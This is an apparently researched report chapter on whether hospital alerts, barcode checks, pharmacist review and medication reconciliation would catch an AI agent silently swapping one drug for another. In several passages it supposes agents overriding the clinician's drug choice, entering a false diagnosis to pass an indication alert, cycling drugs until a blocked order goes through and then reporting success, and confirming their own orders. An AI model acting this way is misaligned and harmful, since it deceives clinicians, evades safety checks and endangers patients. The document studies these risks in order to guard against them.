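- The prescriber abandoned the order after the alert.
- The same prescriber ordered a different drug for the same patient within five minutes.
- The two drug names were similar in spelling and sound, by a computed score.
- Two clinicians independently read the chart and found no plausible reason for the first drug.

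Prescribers abandoned the order after 2,410 of 127,458 alerts (1.9%). Of these abandoned orders, 731 passed the computer's tests, and clinicians confirmed 176 as intercepted confusions, or 1.4 per 1,000 alerts. The order went ahead after the other 98.1% of alerts. The published counts do not separate prescribers who clicked OK from those who responded properly by adding a missing diagnosis, so 98.1% is not an override rate.

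In 100 of the 176 cases, the prescriber switched from fluticasone to nasal fluticasone, which is the same drug in a different form. Without those cases, the rate is about 0.6 per 1,000 alerts. Hydralazine triggered 4,346 alerts and accounted for 11 interceptions. In two of these, the prescriber went on to order hydroxyzine, so the alert caught the exact mistake in the example twice in almost six years.

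Most alerts probably fired on correct orders for patients with incomplete problem lists, so the low rate does not mean that the alerts missed most errors. Nobody knows how many confusions they missed. Galanter and colleagues estimate that wrong-drug errors in general occur at a rate of one or more per thousand prescriptions, roughly the rate at which their alerts intercepted confusions.

For agents, how the alert worked matters more than how often it worked. The software compared the drug with the problem list, so an alert on a mistaken hydralazine order looks the same as one on a correct order with a missing diagnosis. The prescriber has to tell them apart. The researchers think the alert helped by forcing a brief "time out" in which prescribers noticed their slip. Prescribers did this by comparing the drug with what they had meant to order. An agent that misread hydroxyzine as hydralazine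 can't correct itself this way unless it goes back to the clinician's original words.

This system would have missed the rivaroxaban swap for two reasons. To limit false alarms, the hospital chose drugs with few possible uses, and its list included no anticoagulants. Even if the list had included them, a listed diagnosis of atrial fibrillation would have prevented the alert. Galanter and colleagues suspect that listed problems suppressed many alerts on wrong orders in their data. In their chart review, they allowed for this by asking whether a drug made sense at that moment, which the alert rule did not check. For example, they did not accept a history of high blood pressure as a reason to give a new blood-pressure drug to a patient whose pressure was dangerously low.

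### Starting from the indication

Software can also prompt the prescriber for the indication before the order is complete and use it to calculate the dose. Feather, Clarke and colleagues (2024) tested Touchdose, a tool they had developed to do this, in *Comparing safety, performance and user perceptions of a patient-specific indication-based prescribing tool*. The prescriber enters a drug and an indication, and Touchdose uses these and the patient's EHR data to calculate a dose, based mainly on the British National Formulary, the standard UK drug reference.

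Twenty doctors and four prescribing pharmacists at a London hospital trust each wrote ten orders for invented patients, five with the tool and five with the hospital's usual resources, in a random sequence. They read each case on paper and typed the final order into the hospital's system by hand. Four pharmacists judged the possible errors without knowing which method had produced each order.

At least one error appeared in 34 of 120 orders with the usual resources and in 8 of 120 with the tool. The median time per order fell from 198 to 164 seconds, and 23 of the 24 participants found the work less demanding. Five of the eight remaining mistakes happened because the participant misread the patient's details in the written case, which left the tool working from the wrong facts.

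The trial was small, and the researchers chose less common drugs so that participants could not rely on memory. The 28.3% error rate is therefore probably not typical of an ordinary ward. But the gap between the two methods is large enough to suggest a real benefit, at least for difficult doses.

Nearly all the benefit also came from fewer dosing errors, which affected 31 orders without the tool and 8 with it. The researchers defined an error as a departure from the formulary or local guidelines in dose, route, frequency, patient, formulation or brand, which did not include choosing the wrong drug. If an agent entered rivaroxaban and atrial fibrillation, a tool like this would presumably return the right dose of rivaroxaban, making the swap look even more like good practice. The tool also let prescribers look up drugs by condition, but no participant did so, and both anticoagulants would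 belong on the list for atrial fibrillation anyway.

### What a closed loop confirms

Once an order has passed the software and the pharmacist, closed-loop checks begin. In the larger US hospitals that Shermock and colleagues describe, the pharmacy supplies most drugs as single doses, each with its own barcode. Staff scan the packages when they stock and dispense them. At the bedside, the software checks the product number in the barcode against the active order. If a nurse has taken an urgent drug from the cabinet without a verified order, the record shows the removal so staff can match it to an order later.

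Helsinki's loop is less complete because the hospital did not yet have single-dose packages when Shermock and colleagues wrote. Nurses prepared each dose on the ward, up to two hours before giving it, and scanned the outer package. That scan can confirm that the nurse took the right box, but it can't detect whether the nurse took out two tablets instead of one. Nurses double-check by hand when a drug has no barcode or is especially dangerous. The new system was still a large improvement on the old one, in which software warned only about allergies and interactions, and staff set out drugs for the next 24 hours at once.

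An administration error is a dose that differs from the order, so the drop in such errors that Poon and colleagues found means that patients more often received what was ordered, whether or not the order was correct.

For the patient whose clinician chose apixaban, every check passes. The order is for rivaroxaban 20 mg, the cabinet releases rivaroxaban 20 mg, the barcode matches, and the record lists the dose as given. If a nurse who was on the ward round remembers the clinician's decision and takes out apixaban, the scanner rejects it as the wrong drug. A well-run closed loop therefore delivers the agent's choice, rather than the clinician's, more reliably than a poorly run one would.

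A closed-loop check starts from the order, which was reasonable when clinicians entered orders themselves. But if an agent alters an order after it is signed, the check matches the drug to the altered version.

### Who answers the warning

Both the prescribing software's rules and the closed-loop checks are designed for a person at the screen who knows what they want. When an agent prepares the order, a warning could reach the clinician, the agent or nobody.

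In the best case, the agent only drafts and warnings appear at signing, so they go to the clinician. But warnings triggered by selecting a drug or dose may appear while the agent is filling in the form, and the clinician who sees the finished draft may not learn about them. A clinician signing a batch of drafts is probably also less likely to notice a wrong name than the Chicago prescribers, who had just picked the drug themselves.

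If the agent sends the order straight to the record's server, which warnings it receives depends on how the hospital built the connection. A pop-up designed for a screen may have no equivalent in a message between two programs. Hospitals that set warning levels by role would also have to decide which role an agent has. An agent given a senior physician's settings could get fewer warnings than a trainee would.

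An agent that receives warnings doesn't tire of them, and it could read each one in full and cancel a tenfold overdose that a rushed doctor might approve. The indication alert is a harder case, because an agent can easily get past it by picking a diagnosis from the list. Guo and colleagues found that agents covered up failures more often when they had to give an answer in a fixed format. An agent that answered "high blood pressure" to get the hydralazine order through would also add a false diagnosis to the problem list, which later checks would treat as fact.

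Warnings might even lead an agent to substitute drugs without telling the clinician. If the clinician asks for a drug that triggers a hard stop, or one that the hospital's system doesn't offer, a doctor entering the order would knowingly choose something else. An agent told to finish the orders might try similar drugs until one went through, then report the task as done. No study cited here tested this, but a hospital could do so cheaply by giving an agent a blocked order and watching what it orders next.

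Co and colleagues recommend testing AI applications for medication ordering at least once a year, much as Leapfrog tests hospitals, partly because such systems can drift as local data change. The current test would need adapting because it requires a licensed prescriber, not even a nurse or pharmacist, to enter the orders, and it ends once the prescriber has written down the warning. A version for agents would have to continue to the signed order and compare the drug on it with the one the tester requested.

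## Pharmacist verification

After the clinician signs the rivaroxaban order, a hospital pharmacist is usually the next person to look at it. Unlike prescribing software, the pharmacist can doubt an order that breaks no rule and ask the clinician about it. Asking is the most important step in catching a silent substitution, because the clinician knows which drug they chose.

### What the pharmacist checks

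Signed orders wait in an electronic queue. The pharmacist sees the drug, dose, route and frequency, along with any warnings from decision support, and can open the rest of the patient's record. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that sets safety conditions for US hospitals, tells its inspectors what the pharmacist's review should cover. The table below applies the main questions from CMS's *Revisions to State Operations Manual (SOM), Appendix A* (2015) to the two swaps.

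| Question about the order | Rivaroxaban in place of apixaban | Hydralazine in place of hydroxyzine |
|---|---|---|
| Does the drug suit the patient's condition? | Yes, atrial fibrillation | No, unless the patient has high blood pressure |
| Are the dose, frequency and route right? | Yes | Yes, at a usual dose |
| Does it duplicate another drug? | No, because there is no apixaban order | No |
| Does it conflict with allergies, other drugs, test results or diseases? | No | Probably not |

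The list does not include checking whether the drug is the one the clinician chose. The order may not help either, because CMS requires it to include the drug, dose, frequency, route and prescriber's name, but not the reason for the drug. The Joint Commission, a private body that accredits US hospitals, lets each hospital define when an order must state the reason (*Prepublication Standards*, 2025). A pharmacist who wants to know why this patient needs rivaroxaban may have to look in the problem list or the notes.

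CMS also expects hospitals to forbid orders that contain only "resume previous orders", so someone has to turn an instruction such as "continue the home medicines" into a list of named drugs. If an agent does that job, the pharmacist receives the agent's list rather than the clinician's words.

CMS expects pharmacists to resolve questions about an order with the prescriber and record the discussion. They may telephone or use secure messaging, which Shermock and colleagues describe in both US and Finnish hospitals. Only this conversation compares the order with the clinician's decision, and it happens only if the order looks odd. The question also has to reach the clinician. If a hospital let an agent answer routine pharmacy messages, the agent could end up confirming its own order.

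### Orders that skip the review

The federal regulation requires only that hospitals control and distribute drugs according to accepted standards of practice. The guidance to inspectors adds that a pharmacist should review every order before the pharmacy dispenses the first dose, except in emergencies. CMS revised parts of its hospital guidance in March 2026, but *Technical Corrections to the State Operations Manual (SOM) Appendix A* (2026) does not list the passage on pharmacist review among the changes.

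The Joint Commission had a similar rule with more detailed exceptions, but stopped listing it as a separate requirement in January 2026. It also dropped the requirement that pharmacists settle all concerns with the prescriber before dispensing. According to the *Prepublication Standards*, other requirements replaced the deleted ones, or their content moved into guidance for surveyors. As long as the federal guidance stands, the change probably makes little difference on the wards.

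Between them, the old rule and the current ones let these orders reach a patient without a pharmacist's prior review:

- **Urgent orders**, when waiting would harm the patient.
- **Orders under a practitioner's direct control**, when a physician or other licensed practitioner orders, prepares and gives the drug. Emergency departments could apply this broadly: a nurse could give the drug as long as a practitioner was available to step in.
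- **Orders placed while the pharmacy is closed.** Another qualified professional reviews them at the time, and a pharmacist does so afterwards.
- **Cabinet overrides**, when a nurse takes a drug before verification. The Joint Commission's *National Performance Goals* (2025) require a policy on which overrides the hospital will review and how often, but not a review of every one.
- **Orders to stop a drug.** The Joint Commission's *Medication Dispensing*, an answer to hospitals' questions that predates the 2026 changes, says the review requirement does not apply to these.

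Several of these could affect the patient with atrial fibrillation. Rivaroxaban is taken with the evening meal, when a small hospital's pharmacy may have closed, so the patient might take a tablet before a pharmacist sees the order. An override is less likely because this patient does not need rivaroxaban urgently.

The exemption for stopping a drug matters if the swap happens later in the stay. If an agent stopped apixaban after the patient had taken it on the ward for two days and ordered rivaroxaban instead, the pharmacist would have to review only the new order. If the agent ordered no replacement, the pharmacist would not have to review anything, and the patient would have no protection against stroke.

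### How many errors pharmacists catch

Hospitals usually count interventions, meaning the times a pharmacist changed or questioned an order. *A Methodological Assessment of Pharmacist Therapeutic Intervention Documentation (TID)* (Alwadie, Naeem and colleagues, 2021) reports 14,144 interventions on about 155,649 inpatient orders over three months at a hospital in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia. The study treats the resulting 9.1% as the rate of prescribing errors.

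The 9.1% figure is the share of all orders on which pharmacists intervened. Calculating their detection rate, the share of wrong orders they caught, would require knowing how many orders were wrong. If every intervention fixed a real error, pharmacists could have reached 9.1% by catching 91% of errors when 10% of orders were wrong, or about 30% of errors when 30% were wrong. Alwadie and colleagues acknowledge that their count leaves out errors the pharmacists missed.

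Many of the interventions did not fix an error in the usual sense. Of 2,405 sampled interventions, about 40% corrected a drug's dilution and 27.7% were automatic substitutions, most of them involving potassium chloride. A regional committee had approved one standard infusion in place of two others, and pharmacists made the change without contacting the doctor, then logged it. In 66.5% of the sampled records, the reason the pharmacist entered was not the real one, which the researchers attribute to fatigue with documentation. A hospital searching such a log for silent substitutions would have to separate them from thousands of mislabeled routine changes.

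#### A before-and-after comparison in China

Better evidence of how much a review can miss comes from a hospital in Guangxi, China, where a central pharmacy service prepares intravenous drugs. *The impact of pharmacist oriented mode on risk control* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2021) compared 2018 with the year from June 2019, after the service had changed how it worked. In 2018, software reviewed each prescription and sent unsuitable ones back to the doctor. The researchers said wrong prescriptions got through because the software was out of date, pharmacists had too little time, and they relied on the software too much.

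In the second period, pharmacists also reviewed the prescriptions that the software had approved. They kept the software up to date and told doctors about their prescribing mistakes. The service no longer accepted prescriptions at all hours, which gave pharmacists more time for each one.

The pharmacists identified 94 improper prescriptions out of 39,798 (0.24%) in the first period and 400 out of 39,810 (1%) in the second. Prescriptions for the wrong drug rose from 8 to 44. The same pharmacists worked in both periods, so a difference in skill probably doesn't explain the increase.

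If doctors made improper prescriptions equally often in both years, the original process caught at most 24% of them, and possibly fewer, since the new process presumably missed some too. The study had no comparison group, and the service made several changes together, so nobody can separate the effect of the manual review from the effects of better software and more time. Doctors may also have prescribed differently in the second year, although feedback on their mistakes should have reduced errors.

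#### Tests with known errors

A few studies have measured detection directly, using cases with errors known to the researchers. In *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, pharmacists reviewed prescriptions with and without help from a language model. Working alone, they caught 55% of the faulty prescriptions. These were outpatient prescriptions, and hospital pharmacists with a full inpatient record might do better or worse.

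Staff can also miss a wrong product in front of them. In *A room of errors simulation to improve pharmacy operators' knowledge*, four pharmacists and ten technicians looked for errors that researchers had planted in the preparation of chemotherapy, and found 70.4% on average. Thirteen of the 14 noticed a vial of the wrong cancer drug, but only eight noticed a bag of glucose instead of saline. The exercise tested drug preparation rather than order review, so the results are weak evidence of how often a pharmacist would question a prescription.

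All these tests count mistakes that a reviewer can recognise from the case. If a clinician chose apixaban but the order is for rivaroxaban at the right dose, a reviewer can recognise the mistake only if the case also includes the clinician's decision. Detection rates for ordinary prescribing errors therefore probably overestimate how often reviewers would catch silent swaps like this one.

### Time per order

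The National University Health System in Singapore reports that its pharmacists review almost 6,600 medication orders a day and spend about 310 hours a week on it (NUHS, 2026). That averages roughly 24 seconds per order if the daily figure applies to all seven days, or about 34 seconds if it applies only to weekdays.

Pharmacists at Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital system, took an estimated median of 10 seconds to verify an order for any of ten common drugs, and 4 seconds or less in a quarter of cases. Ojha, Anderson and colleagues (2024), in *Design and evaluation of an electronic prospective medication order review system*, calculated these times from the gaps between verification timestamps. Most of the drugs were simple ones, such as laxatives and acetaminophen (paracetamol), for which 10 seconds may well be enough.

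The time pharmacists spend verifying an order is too short for them to find and read the clinician's plan, except perhaps when the record shows the plan beside the order. At NUHS, notes, orders and laboratory results are often in different places, and pharmacists have to switch between them by hand. If reading the plan took an extra half minute per order, then at 6,600 orders a day it would add 385 hours a week, more than doubling the time NUHS now spends on verification. With the present staff, pharmacists probably couldn't follow an instruction to read every note.

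### Automatic approval

One response to the workload is to let software approve routine orders and send pharmacists the rest. Ojha and colleagues tested how this might work across Mayo Clinic's hospitals over five days in April 2022. Pharmacists wrote approval rules for ten of the drugs they verified most often. They included some higher-risk drugs, such as potassium chloride and the antipsychotic haloperidol, to test the system's limits. The rules covered doses, routes, frequencies, allergies, laboratory values, duplicates and interactions.

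The software ran in the background and had no effect on care. Pharmacists reviewed the same orders as usual, without seeing the software's decisions.

| Outcome of the usual review | Software would approve | Software would refer to a pharmacist |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist approved the order | 7,388 | 5,745 |
| Someone rejected, changed or cancelled the order | 105 | 166 |

The software would have approved 7,388 of the 13,133 orders that pharmacists approved, or 56%. Pharmacists had approved 98.6% of all the orders the software would have approved.

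In the study, 98.0% of all orders passed the usual review, so software that approved orders at random would have scored nearly as well as the study's software. The software's rules did sort the orders to some extent. Staff rejected, changed or cancelled 2.8% of the orders that the software would have referred, against 1.4% of those it would have approved. Of the 271 orders that staff rejected, changed or cancelled, the software would have approved 105.

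Most of those 105 look harmless. Just under half involved schedule changes. In another 19, the software and the pharmacist both identified a pair of duplicate orders but kept different ones. Ojha and colleagues found no change that pointed to a significant safety problem with the software.

The study treated the pharmacist's decision as the correct answer, so it could not measure how many errors the software and the pharmacist both missed. If an agent had swapped one suitable drug for another and the pharmacist had approved it, the software's approval would have counted as a success.

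#### The case for automation

Ojha and colleagues argue that the present system treats every order as equally important, so pharmacists spend time reviewing laxative orders that they could spend on patients. An earlier study they cite estimated that hospitals could save 4.1 to 7.6 seconds of pharmacist time per order if they stopped requiring review of simple orders. Software also applies its rules consistently throughout a shift.

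The best argument for leaving the simplest orders unchecked is that pharmacists could use the time to catch silent substitutions elsewhere. NUHS wants them to join more ward rounds, where they would hear clinicians choose treatments. A pharmacist who has heard the clinician say "continue the apixaban" knows which drug was intended, and the order queue doesn't show that. Moving pharmacists from the queue to the ward could therefore catch more substitutions overall.

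Any gains on the ward depend on hospitals keeping their pharmacists. NUHS also expects its pharmacy AI platform to save up to $2 million. If a hospital took all the savings as money by cutting pharmacists, it would lose some of the review without getting those gains.

#### The case against

Approval rules use much the same information as prescribing software, so a swap that passes the software's checks will usually pass the approval rules too. If a hospital extended automatic approval to anticoagulants, which were not among Mayo Clinic's ten drugs, the clinician's signed rivaroxaban order could reach the ward without anyone in the pharmacy reading it.

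Agents could make the problem worse. An agent that kept trying drugs until an order went through would tend to settle on drugs that the software approves automatically, and a pharmacist would no longer see those orders. A hospital should test for this before it lets software approve orders that agents draft.

US rules also limit automatic verification. In *Medication Dispensing*, the Joint Commission said that hospitals may not automatically verify selected drugs as a blanket practice, but may consider the technology in narrow cases, such as when a practitioner is present and controls the whole process. The Joint Commission has since removed the rule cited there as a separate requirement, but CMS still expects a pharmacist to review all non-emergency orders. Ojha and colleagues ran their software silently partly to stay within pharmacy regulations.

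A reasonable compromise would limit automatic approval to drugs for which a wrong choice does little harm, and exclude any order that an agent wrote or changed. The record would then have to identify those orders.

### AI tools that help the pharmacist

Other tools flag orders that may be wrong and leave the decision to the pharmacist. The results so far are promising for ordinary errors. In *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, help from a language model running on the hospital's own computers raised pharmacists' sensitivity from 55% to 98%, with almost no change in how often they wrongly flagged a good prescription. Average review time fell from 2.33 to 1.12 minutes. Giving the model exact matches from a drug knowledge base cut its rate of invented statements from 19.7% to 4.7%.

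*Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* reports a smaller benefit on cases that seem to have been harder. The researchers wrote 91 error scenarios based on 40 invented patients in 16 specialties. They compared a language model alone, pharmacists alone, and pharmacists using the model. Pharmacists using the model did best, with 61% accuracy, but still missed about four in ten errors. For errors that could cause serious harm, they were 1.5 times as accurate as pharmacists alone.

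The difference between 98% and 61% suggests that a tool may not perform as well in a new hospital as it did in its own trial. In both studies, though, pharmacists caught more problems with a model than without one.

NUHS plans to introduce a tool called MedVerify gradually from the end of 2027. It has already flagged an order that combined metoclopramide, for nausea, with the antipsychotic olanzapine, a pair that can cause movement disorders. NUHS reports about 95% accuracy in early testing, but that figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the test orders were wrong. In the Mayo Clinic study, where 2% of orders failed the usual review, a tool that approved everything would have matched the review 98% of the time. Sensitivity, the share of wrong orders that the tool flags, would be more useful to hospitals.

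MedVerify checks doses, contraindications and interactions, so it would probably approve the rivaroxaban order. But a language model could also compare the order with the clinician's plan, which pharmacists don't have time to do for every order. If the clinician's note is accurate, this comparison should expose the swap. The model would need to read the clinician's own words, not a chart summary written by an agent.

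Pharmacists might also pay less attention to orders that the tool has not flagged. Chen and colleagues listed overdependence on review software among the reasons for missed prescriptions in Guangxi, and that software was much less persuasive than a language model that explains its answers. If a tool reliably catches bad doses, pharmacists could become less likely to double-check an order for the wrong drug at a correct dose.

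### The two swaps when the notes are accurate

If the agent changes only the order, from apixaban to rivaroxaban, the clinician's note will still say "continue apixaban". Every question on the CMS list will still have a satisfactory answer, so the pharmacist will most likely approve the order within half a minute.

The pharmacist can catch the swap only by reading the plan or by already knowing what the patient should take. In either case, a short message to the clinician would settle the question. But nothing about the order prompts the pharmacist to open the note. Even a pharmacist who notices apixaban on the home medication list may assume that the hospital has made a permitted substitution.

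The hydralazine order gives the pharmacist more reason to stop, unless the patient also has high blood pressure. A pharmacist who stops and opens the note will see that it lists hydroxyzine. The increase in the number of wrong-drug prescriptions caught in Guangxi suggests that pharmacists find more of these errors when they have time to look and are expected to.

Whether a pharmacist knows the patient depends on how the hospital organises its pharmacists. Some work on a ward team, while others review orders from a central pharmacy for patients they have never met. CMS notes that hospitals often ask pharmacists to set and adjust doses of anticoagulants, which involves following test results and sometimes asking patients about side effects. A patient might mention apixaban in such a conversation, but rivaroxaban at a fixed dose needs little adjustment, so this patient may never have that conversation.

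Even a ward with its own pharmacist has a different one on some days. Wilkes, Kalfsvel and colleagues (2025), in *Resolution rate of prescribing errors after advice from a specialised hospital pharmacist*, studied a Dutch hospital where a substitute takes over when the ward's specialised pharmacist is away. The substitute knows less about that group of patients and probably was not there when the clinician chose apixaban.

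## Medication reconciliation

Staff who reconcile medicines compare the hospital's orders with what the patient was taking at home, which a pharmacist verifying the rivaroxaban order has little reason to look up. Much of the home list comes from the patient, the family and the community pharmacy. An agent working in the hospital record cannot rewrite those outside sources, although a hospital might ask it to summarise them.

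### Building the list and comparing it

*Implementation of a Medication Reconciliation Toolkit to Improve Patient Safety (MARQUIS2)* (Schnipper, Reyes Nieva and colleagues, 2024) divides medication reconciliation into steps. Staff first establish what the patient takes. They check each drug, dose and frequency when someone writes the orders, correct any discrepancies, and document intended changes. Finally, they give the new list to the patient and to whoever treats the patient next.

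Hospitals call the starting list the "best possible medication history" because any single source may be wrong or incomplete. Cornish, Knowles and colleagues (2005) built such histories at a Toronto teaching hospital for *Unintended Medication Discrepancies at the Time of Hospital Admission*. A pharmacist or student interviewed the patient or a caregiver and inspected the pill bottles or, if these weren't available, relied on the community pharmacy or a written list.

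Two cases show how a patient's medicine bottle and the hospital's chart can each mislead. One patient kept potassium tablets in a bottle labelled with her husband's name and directions for Arthrotec, an anti-inflammatory painkiller, and the hospital ordered Arthrotec for her. Another patient, admitted with a bleeding gut, received an order for the blood-pressure drug ramipril because of a wrong entry in an old volume of the hospital's chart. An agent that reads only the chart could repeat the ramipril mistake, which an interview would expose.

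At admission, staff compare the patient's home medication list with the first hospital orders. At transfer, they compare the old ward's orders with the new ward's. *Unintended medication discrepancies across key stages of the in-hospital medication process* (Hermann, Amann and colleagues, 2026) found 4 unintended discrepancies in 92 transfers between general wards at a Munich hospital, but 45 in 72 transfers to or from intensive care. Intensive care used a separate prescribing system that could not exchange data with the one on the wards.

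At discharge, staff have more records to compare. Onatade, Sawieres and colleagues (2017), in *The incidence and severity of errors in pharmacist-written discharge medication orders*, checked discharge orders at a London hospital against the medication history, the inpatient drug chart and the final discharge document. Pharmacists wrote most of the hospital's discharge orders, and 10 of the 4,258 pharmacist-written orders checked (0.2%) contained an error. Earlier British studies found errors in roughly 6% to 9% of doctors' discharge orders, though under different conditions.

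The comparison at admission and discharge includes the patient's home medication list. At transfer, both lists may come from the hospital's own orders, so a swap already in those orders can pass from one ward to the next without appearing as a difference between the lists.

The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, made medication reconciliation a National Patient Safety Goal in 2005, according to *Study Protocol for the Evaluation of Multidisciplinary Medication Reconciliation Service*. However, Schnipper and colleagues mention reports that staff complied by ticking a box to say they had reconciled the medicines, with no improvement in safety.

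### Intended or unintended

Doctors change many home medicines on purpose when a patient is admitted to hospital. For example, they might pause a blood-pressure drug because the patient's pressure is low. Whoever reconciles the home and hospital lists therefore has to decide whether each difference was intended.

Researchers usually sort differences into intended and documented, intended but undocumented, and unintended. They count only unintended differences as medication errors. *Medication Reconciliation of Patients by Pharmacist at the Time of Admission*, a study on kidney wards, defines "substitution" as stopping a drug without a reason and replacing it with another from the same class, which fits the apixaban case exactly.

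Study teams have found out what the clinician intended in different ways, and a silent substitution would fare differently under each:

- **Toronto:** Cornish and colleagues reviewed every difference with the admitting team and asked whether it was intended.
- **MARQUIS2:** Pharmacists looked in the record for a clinical explanation and spoke to the medical team only "if necessary".
- **Jordan:** In *Impacts of pharmacist-led medication reconciliation on discrepancies and 30-days post-discharge health services*, researchers took undocumented differences to the care team.
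- **Munich:** Two pharmacists judged the differences afterwards from the records. If they could not agree, they classed the change as intended.

Only the Toronto method always asks the clinicians about a discrepancy, whatever the notes say. With the other methods, reviewers may accept a convincing reason in the record without asking anyone. This also affects hospital ratings, because the Leapfrog Group now measures discrepancies the way the MARQUIS2 pharmacists did. A hospital could score well despite unannounced drug substitutions if its notes contained convincing reasons for them.

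Asking about every difference would take time, partly because clinicians often don't document their decisions. In *The Role of the Clinical Pharmacist in Hospital Admission Medication Reconciliation*, 43 of 155 differences (28%) were clinically justified changes that nobody had written down. A missing reason is therefore weak evidence of an error, and a reviewer who sees many missing reasons may stop treating them as suspicious.

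### How often the lists and orders disagree

In Toronto, 81 of 151 patients (53.6%) had at least one unintended discrepancy in their admission orders. All 151 took at least four prescription medicines, so the rate for all patients was probably lower. The count includes only discrepancies that normal care, including queries from ward pharmacists, had not corrected within 48 hours.

Doctors judged that 38.6% of the 140 discrepancies could cause moderate to severe discomfort or worsen the patient's condition. Their initial ratings agreed only modestly, so that percentage is a rough estimate. Nearly half of the discrepancies were omissions. Only 16 involved an incorrect drug, but the doctors rated 11 of those (69%) as potentially harmful, compared with 35% of the other discrepancies.

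More recent figures are similar. In Munich, 92 of 197 patients (46.7%) had an unintended discrepancy at admission in November 2023. About half of the admission discrepancies remained in the discharge letter. The odds of a discrepancy were much lower when a pharmacist took the patient's history than when ward staff did (odds ratio 0.13). Pharmacists took histories on only three of the seven wards, all surgical, so other differences between the wards may explain part of the gap.

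### Fewer discrepancies, and sometimes less harm

Two linked projects tested whether hospitals could reduce these numbers. *Effects of a multifaceted medication reconciliation quality improvement intervention on patient safety* (Schnipper, Mixon and colleagues, 2018) reports on the first, MARQUIS. Five US hospitals received a set of recommended practices and a mentor, and the researchers sampled 1,648 patients. Total unintentional discrepancies fell by 8% a month beyond the existing trend.

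The main outcome, potentially harmful discrepancies, did not clearly fall. The estimate was a 3% monthly drop, with a 95% interval from a 14% drop to an 8% rise. These discrepancies fell at three of the four hospitals that introduced the recommended practices. They rose at the fourth, which also installed a new EHR, and at the fifth hospital, which installed a new EHR but introduced none of the practices.

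MARQUIS2 tested the revised programme at 18 hospitals in the United States and Canada, 17 of which supplied enough data. Discrepancies fell from about 2.85 per patient to 0.98 over 18 months. New systems and clearer roles made no significant difference unless patients also received direct help, such as a trained person taking their medication history or reconciling their discharge orders. In the last six months of the study, patients who received this help averaged 0.93 discrepancies, compared with 2.69 for those who did not.

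The hospitals had applied to take part and the patients were not randomised, so part of that gap may reflect which patients received the help. Even in these motivated hospitals, about 40% of patients were still receiving none of it by the end.

The MARQUIS2 team did not rate the discrepancies for harm, but argued from earlier studies that harmful discrepancies fall along with the total. The first MARQUIS project casts some doubt on that argument, because its total number of discrepancies fell without a clear drop in the harmful ones.

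*Effect of Medication Reconciliation at Hospital Admission on 30-Day Returns to Hospital* (Ceschi, Noseda and colleagues, 2021) reports a Swiss randomised trial of 1,702 patients who were at least 85 years old, took more than ten medicines, or both. Pharmacy staff found discrepancies in 96% of the patients whose medicines they reconciled, with a median of six per patient. Within 30 days of discharge, 39.3% of those patients returned to hospital unexpectedly, against 39.5% of the control group.

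That result does not rule out a modest benefit. The 95% confidence interval ranged from a drop in returns of almost five percentage points to a rise of more than four. The comparison was also uneven. The researchers excluded 496 patients who were assigned to reconciliation but did not receive it. Of the patients left in that group, 29.0% were both very old and on more than ten medicines, compared with 17.2% of the controls. Having sicker patients in the reconciliation group could have hidden some of the benefit.

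Reviews of the randomised trials do not settle whether medication reconciliation works. *The impact of pharmacists-led medicines reconciliation on healthcare outcomes in secondary care* (Cheema, Alhomoud and colleagues, 2018) estimated that pharmacist-led reconciliation cut the risk of a discrepancy by 42%. It also estimated a 22% fall in healthcare use, but the confidence interval extended to no effect, and the trials varied in quality. The Cochrane review *Impact of medication reconciliation for improving transitions of care* (Redmond, Grimes and colleagues, 2018) covered 25 randomised trials, rated the evidence on discrepancies as very low in certainty, and found no certain effect on drug injuries or hospital use.

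Medication reconciliation shows some signs of benefit. Ceschi and colleagues cite a Danish trial in which a medication review at admission plus reconciliation at discharge reduced emergency visits and readmissions over six months. But readmissions related to medicines did not fall significantly, so it is unclear how the programme worked. In Munich, pharmacists linked 37 of the 206 admission discrepancies to a change in the patient's condition, such as high blood pressure when a blood-pressure drug was missing.

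The link is probably weak because most discrepancies are minor and frail patients return to hospital for many other reasons. This matters less for catching silent substitution, because the check needs to turn up a difference that someone then asks about, and trained staff do find differences. The uncertain benefit matters more for funding, because reconciliation took a median of 24 minutes per patient in Toronto and 55 in Switzerland, far longer than pharmacists spend verifying an order.

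### Apixaban on the list, rivaroxaban in the orders

Suppose a patient takes apixaban twice a day at home, but at admission the agent instead orders rivaroxaban, which the patient has never taken. Comparing the home list with the orders reveals the change even if the rivaroxaban dose is suitable, and regardless of whether the agent made a mistake or disagreed with the clinician. The natural question, "Did you mean to change the anticoagulant?", goes to the clinician, who knows the answer.

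An order that the agent reported but never placed shows up the same way. Omissions were the most common discrepancy in both Toronto and Munich, so staff who reconcile medicines are used to finding them.

A reviewer with six discrepancies to resolve may still assume that this one is a permitted therapeutic interchange. The home list may also be wrong. The MARQUIS2 pharmacists separated history errors, in which the list is wrong, from reconciliation errors, in which the list is right but the orders are wrong. If an agent compiled the home list and wrote rivaroxaban there too, its order would match the list, and someone would have to take a second history from the patient or the pharmacy to find the swap.

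### AI-assisted reconciliation

Software could take over some of the slow work of building the list. *AI-Based Automation for Medication Reconciliation* (Tabja Bortesi, Becerra and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 studies published up to June 2024. All dealt with compiling the medication history, mostly by extracting drug names and doses from text. Two also identified discrepancies between lists, and none resolved them. All but one, a usability study, developed models on existing data, so the studies show little about whether such tools would make patients safer.

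Finding drug information in scattered notes could help keep stopped medicines from being restarted by mistake. In Managed Healthcare Executive's *AI can make health system pharmacy faster, safer, smarter* (2026), pharmacist Alan Portnoy describes a relative whose doctor had stopped two or more of her medicines. A small hospital that had not yet joined the larger system's EHR restarted them. Portnoy had the mistake corrected, but a rehabilitation centre then restarted the medicines again. Portnoy, who works for a company that sells drug databases, thinks AI could find such changes when they appear only in a note.

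For silent substitution, the choice of source matters more than the quality of the extraction. Of the 94 studies, 67 used clinical notes and only three used pharmacy records. A tool that builds the home list from hospital notes makes reconciliation much less independent, especially once agents write the notes. One of the two tools that found discrepancies avoided this by asking patients to confirm the extracted list and add missing drugs, then flagging the differences. Another 21 studies used images, mostly to identify pills. A photograph of the patient's apixaban box would give the reviewer evidence that hospital software had not generated.

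### Swaps in the middle of a stay, and new treatments

Hospital staff reconcile medications when a patient is admitted, transferred or discharged. If the agent switches a patient to the wrong anticoagulant on the second day, staff might not compare the orders with the list of drugs the patient takes at home until discharge. The median stay was 7 days in the Toronto study and 11 in the Munich study, so the patient could take the wrong drug for a week or more before that check.

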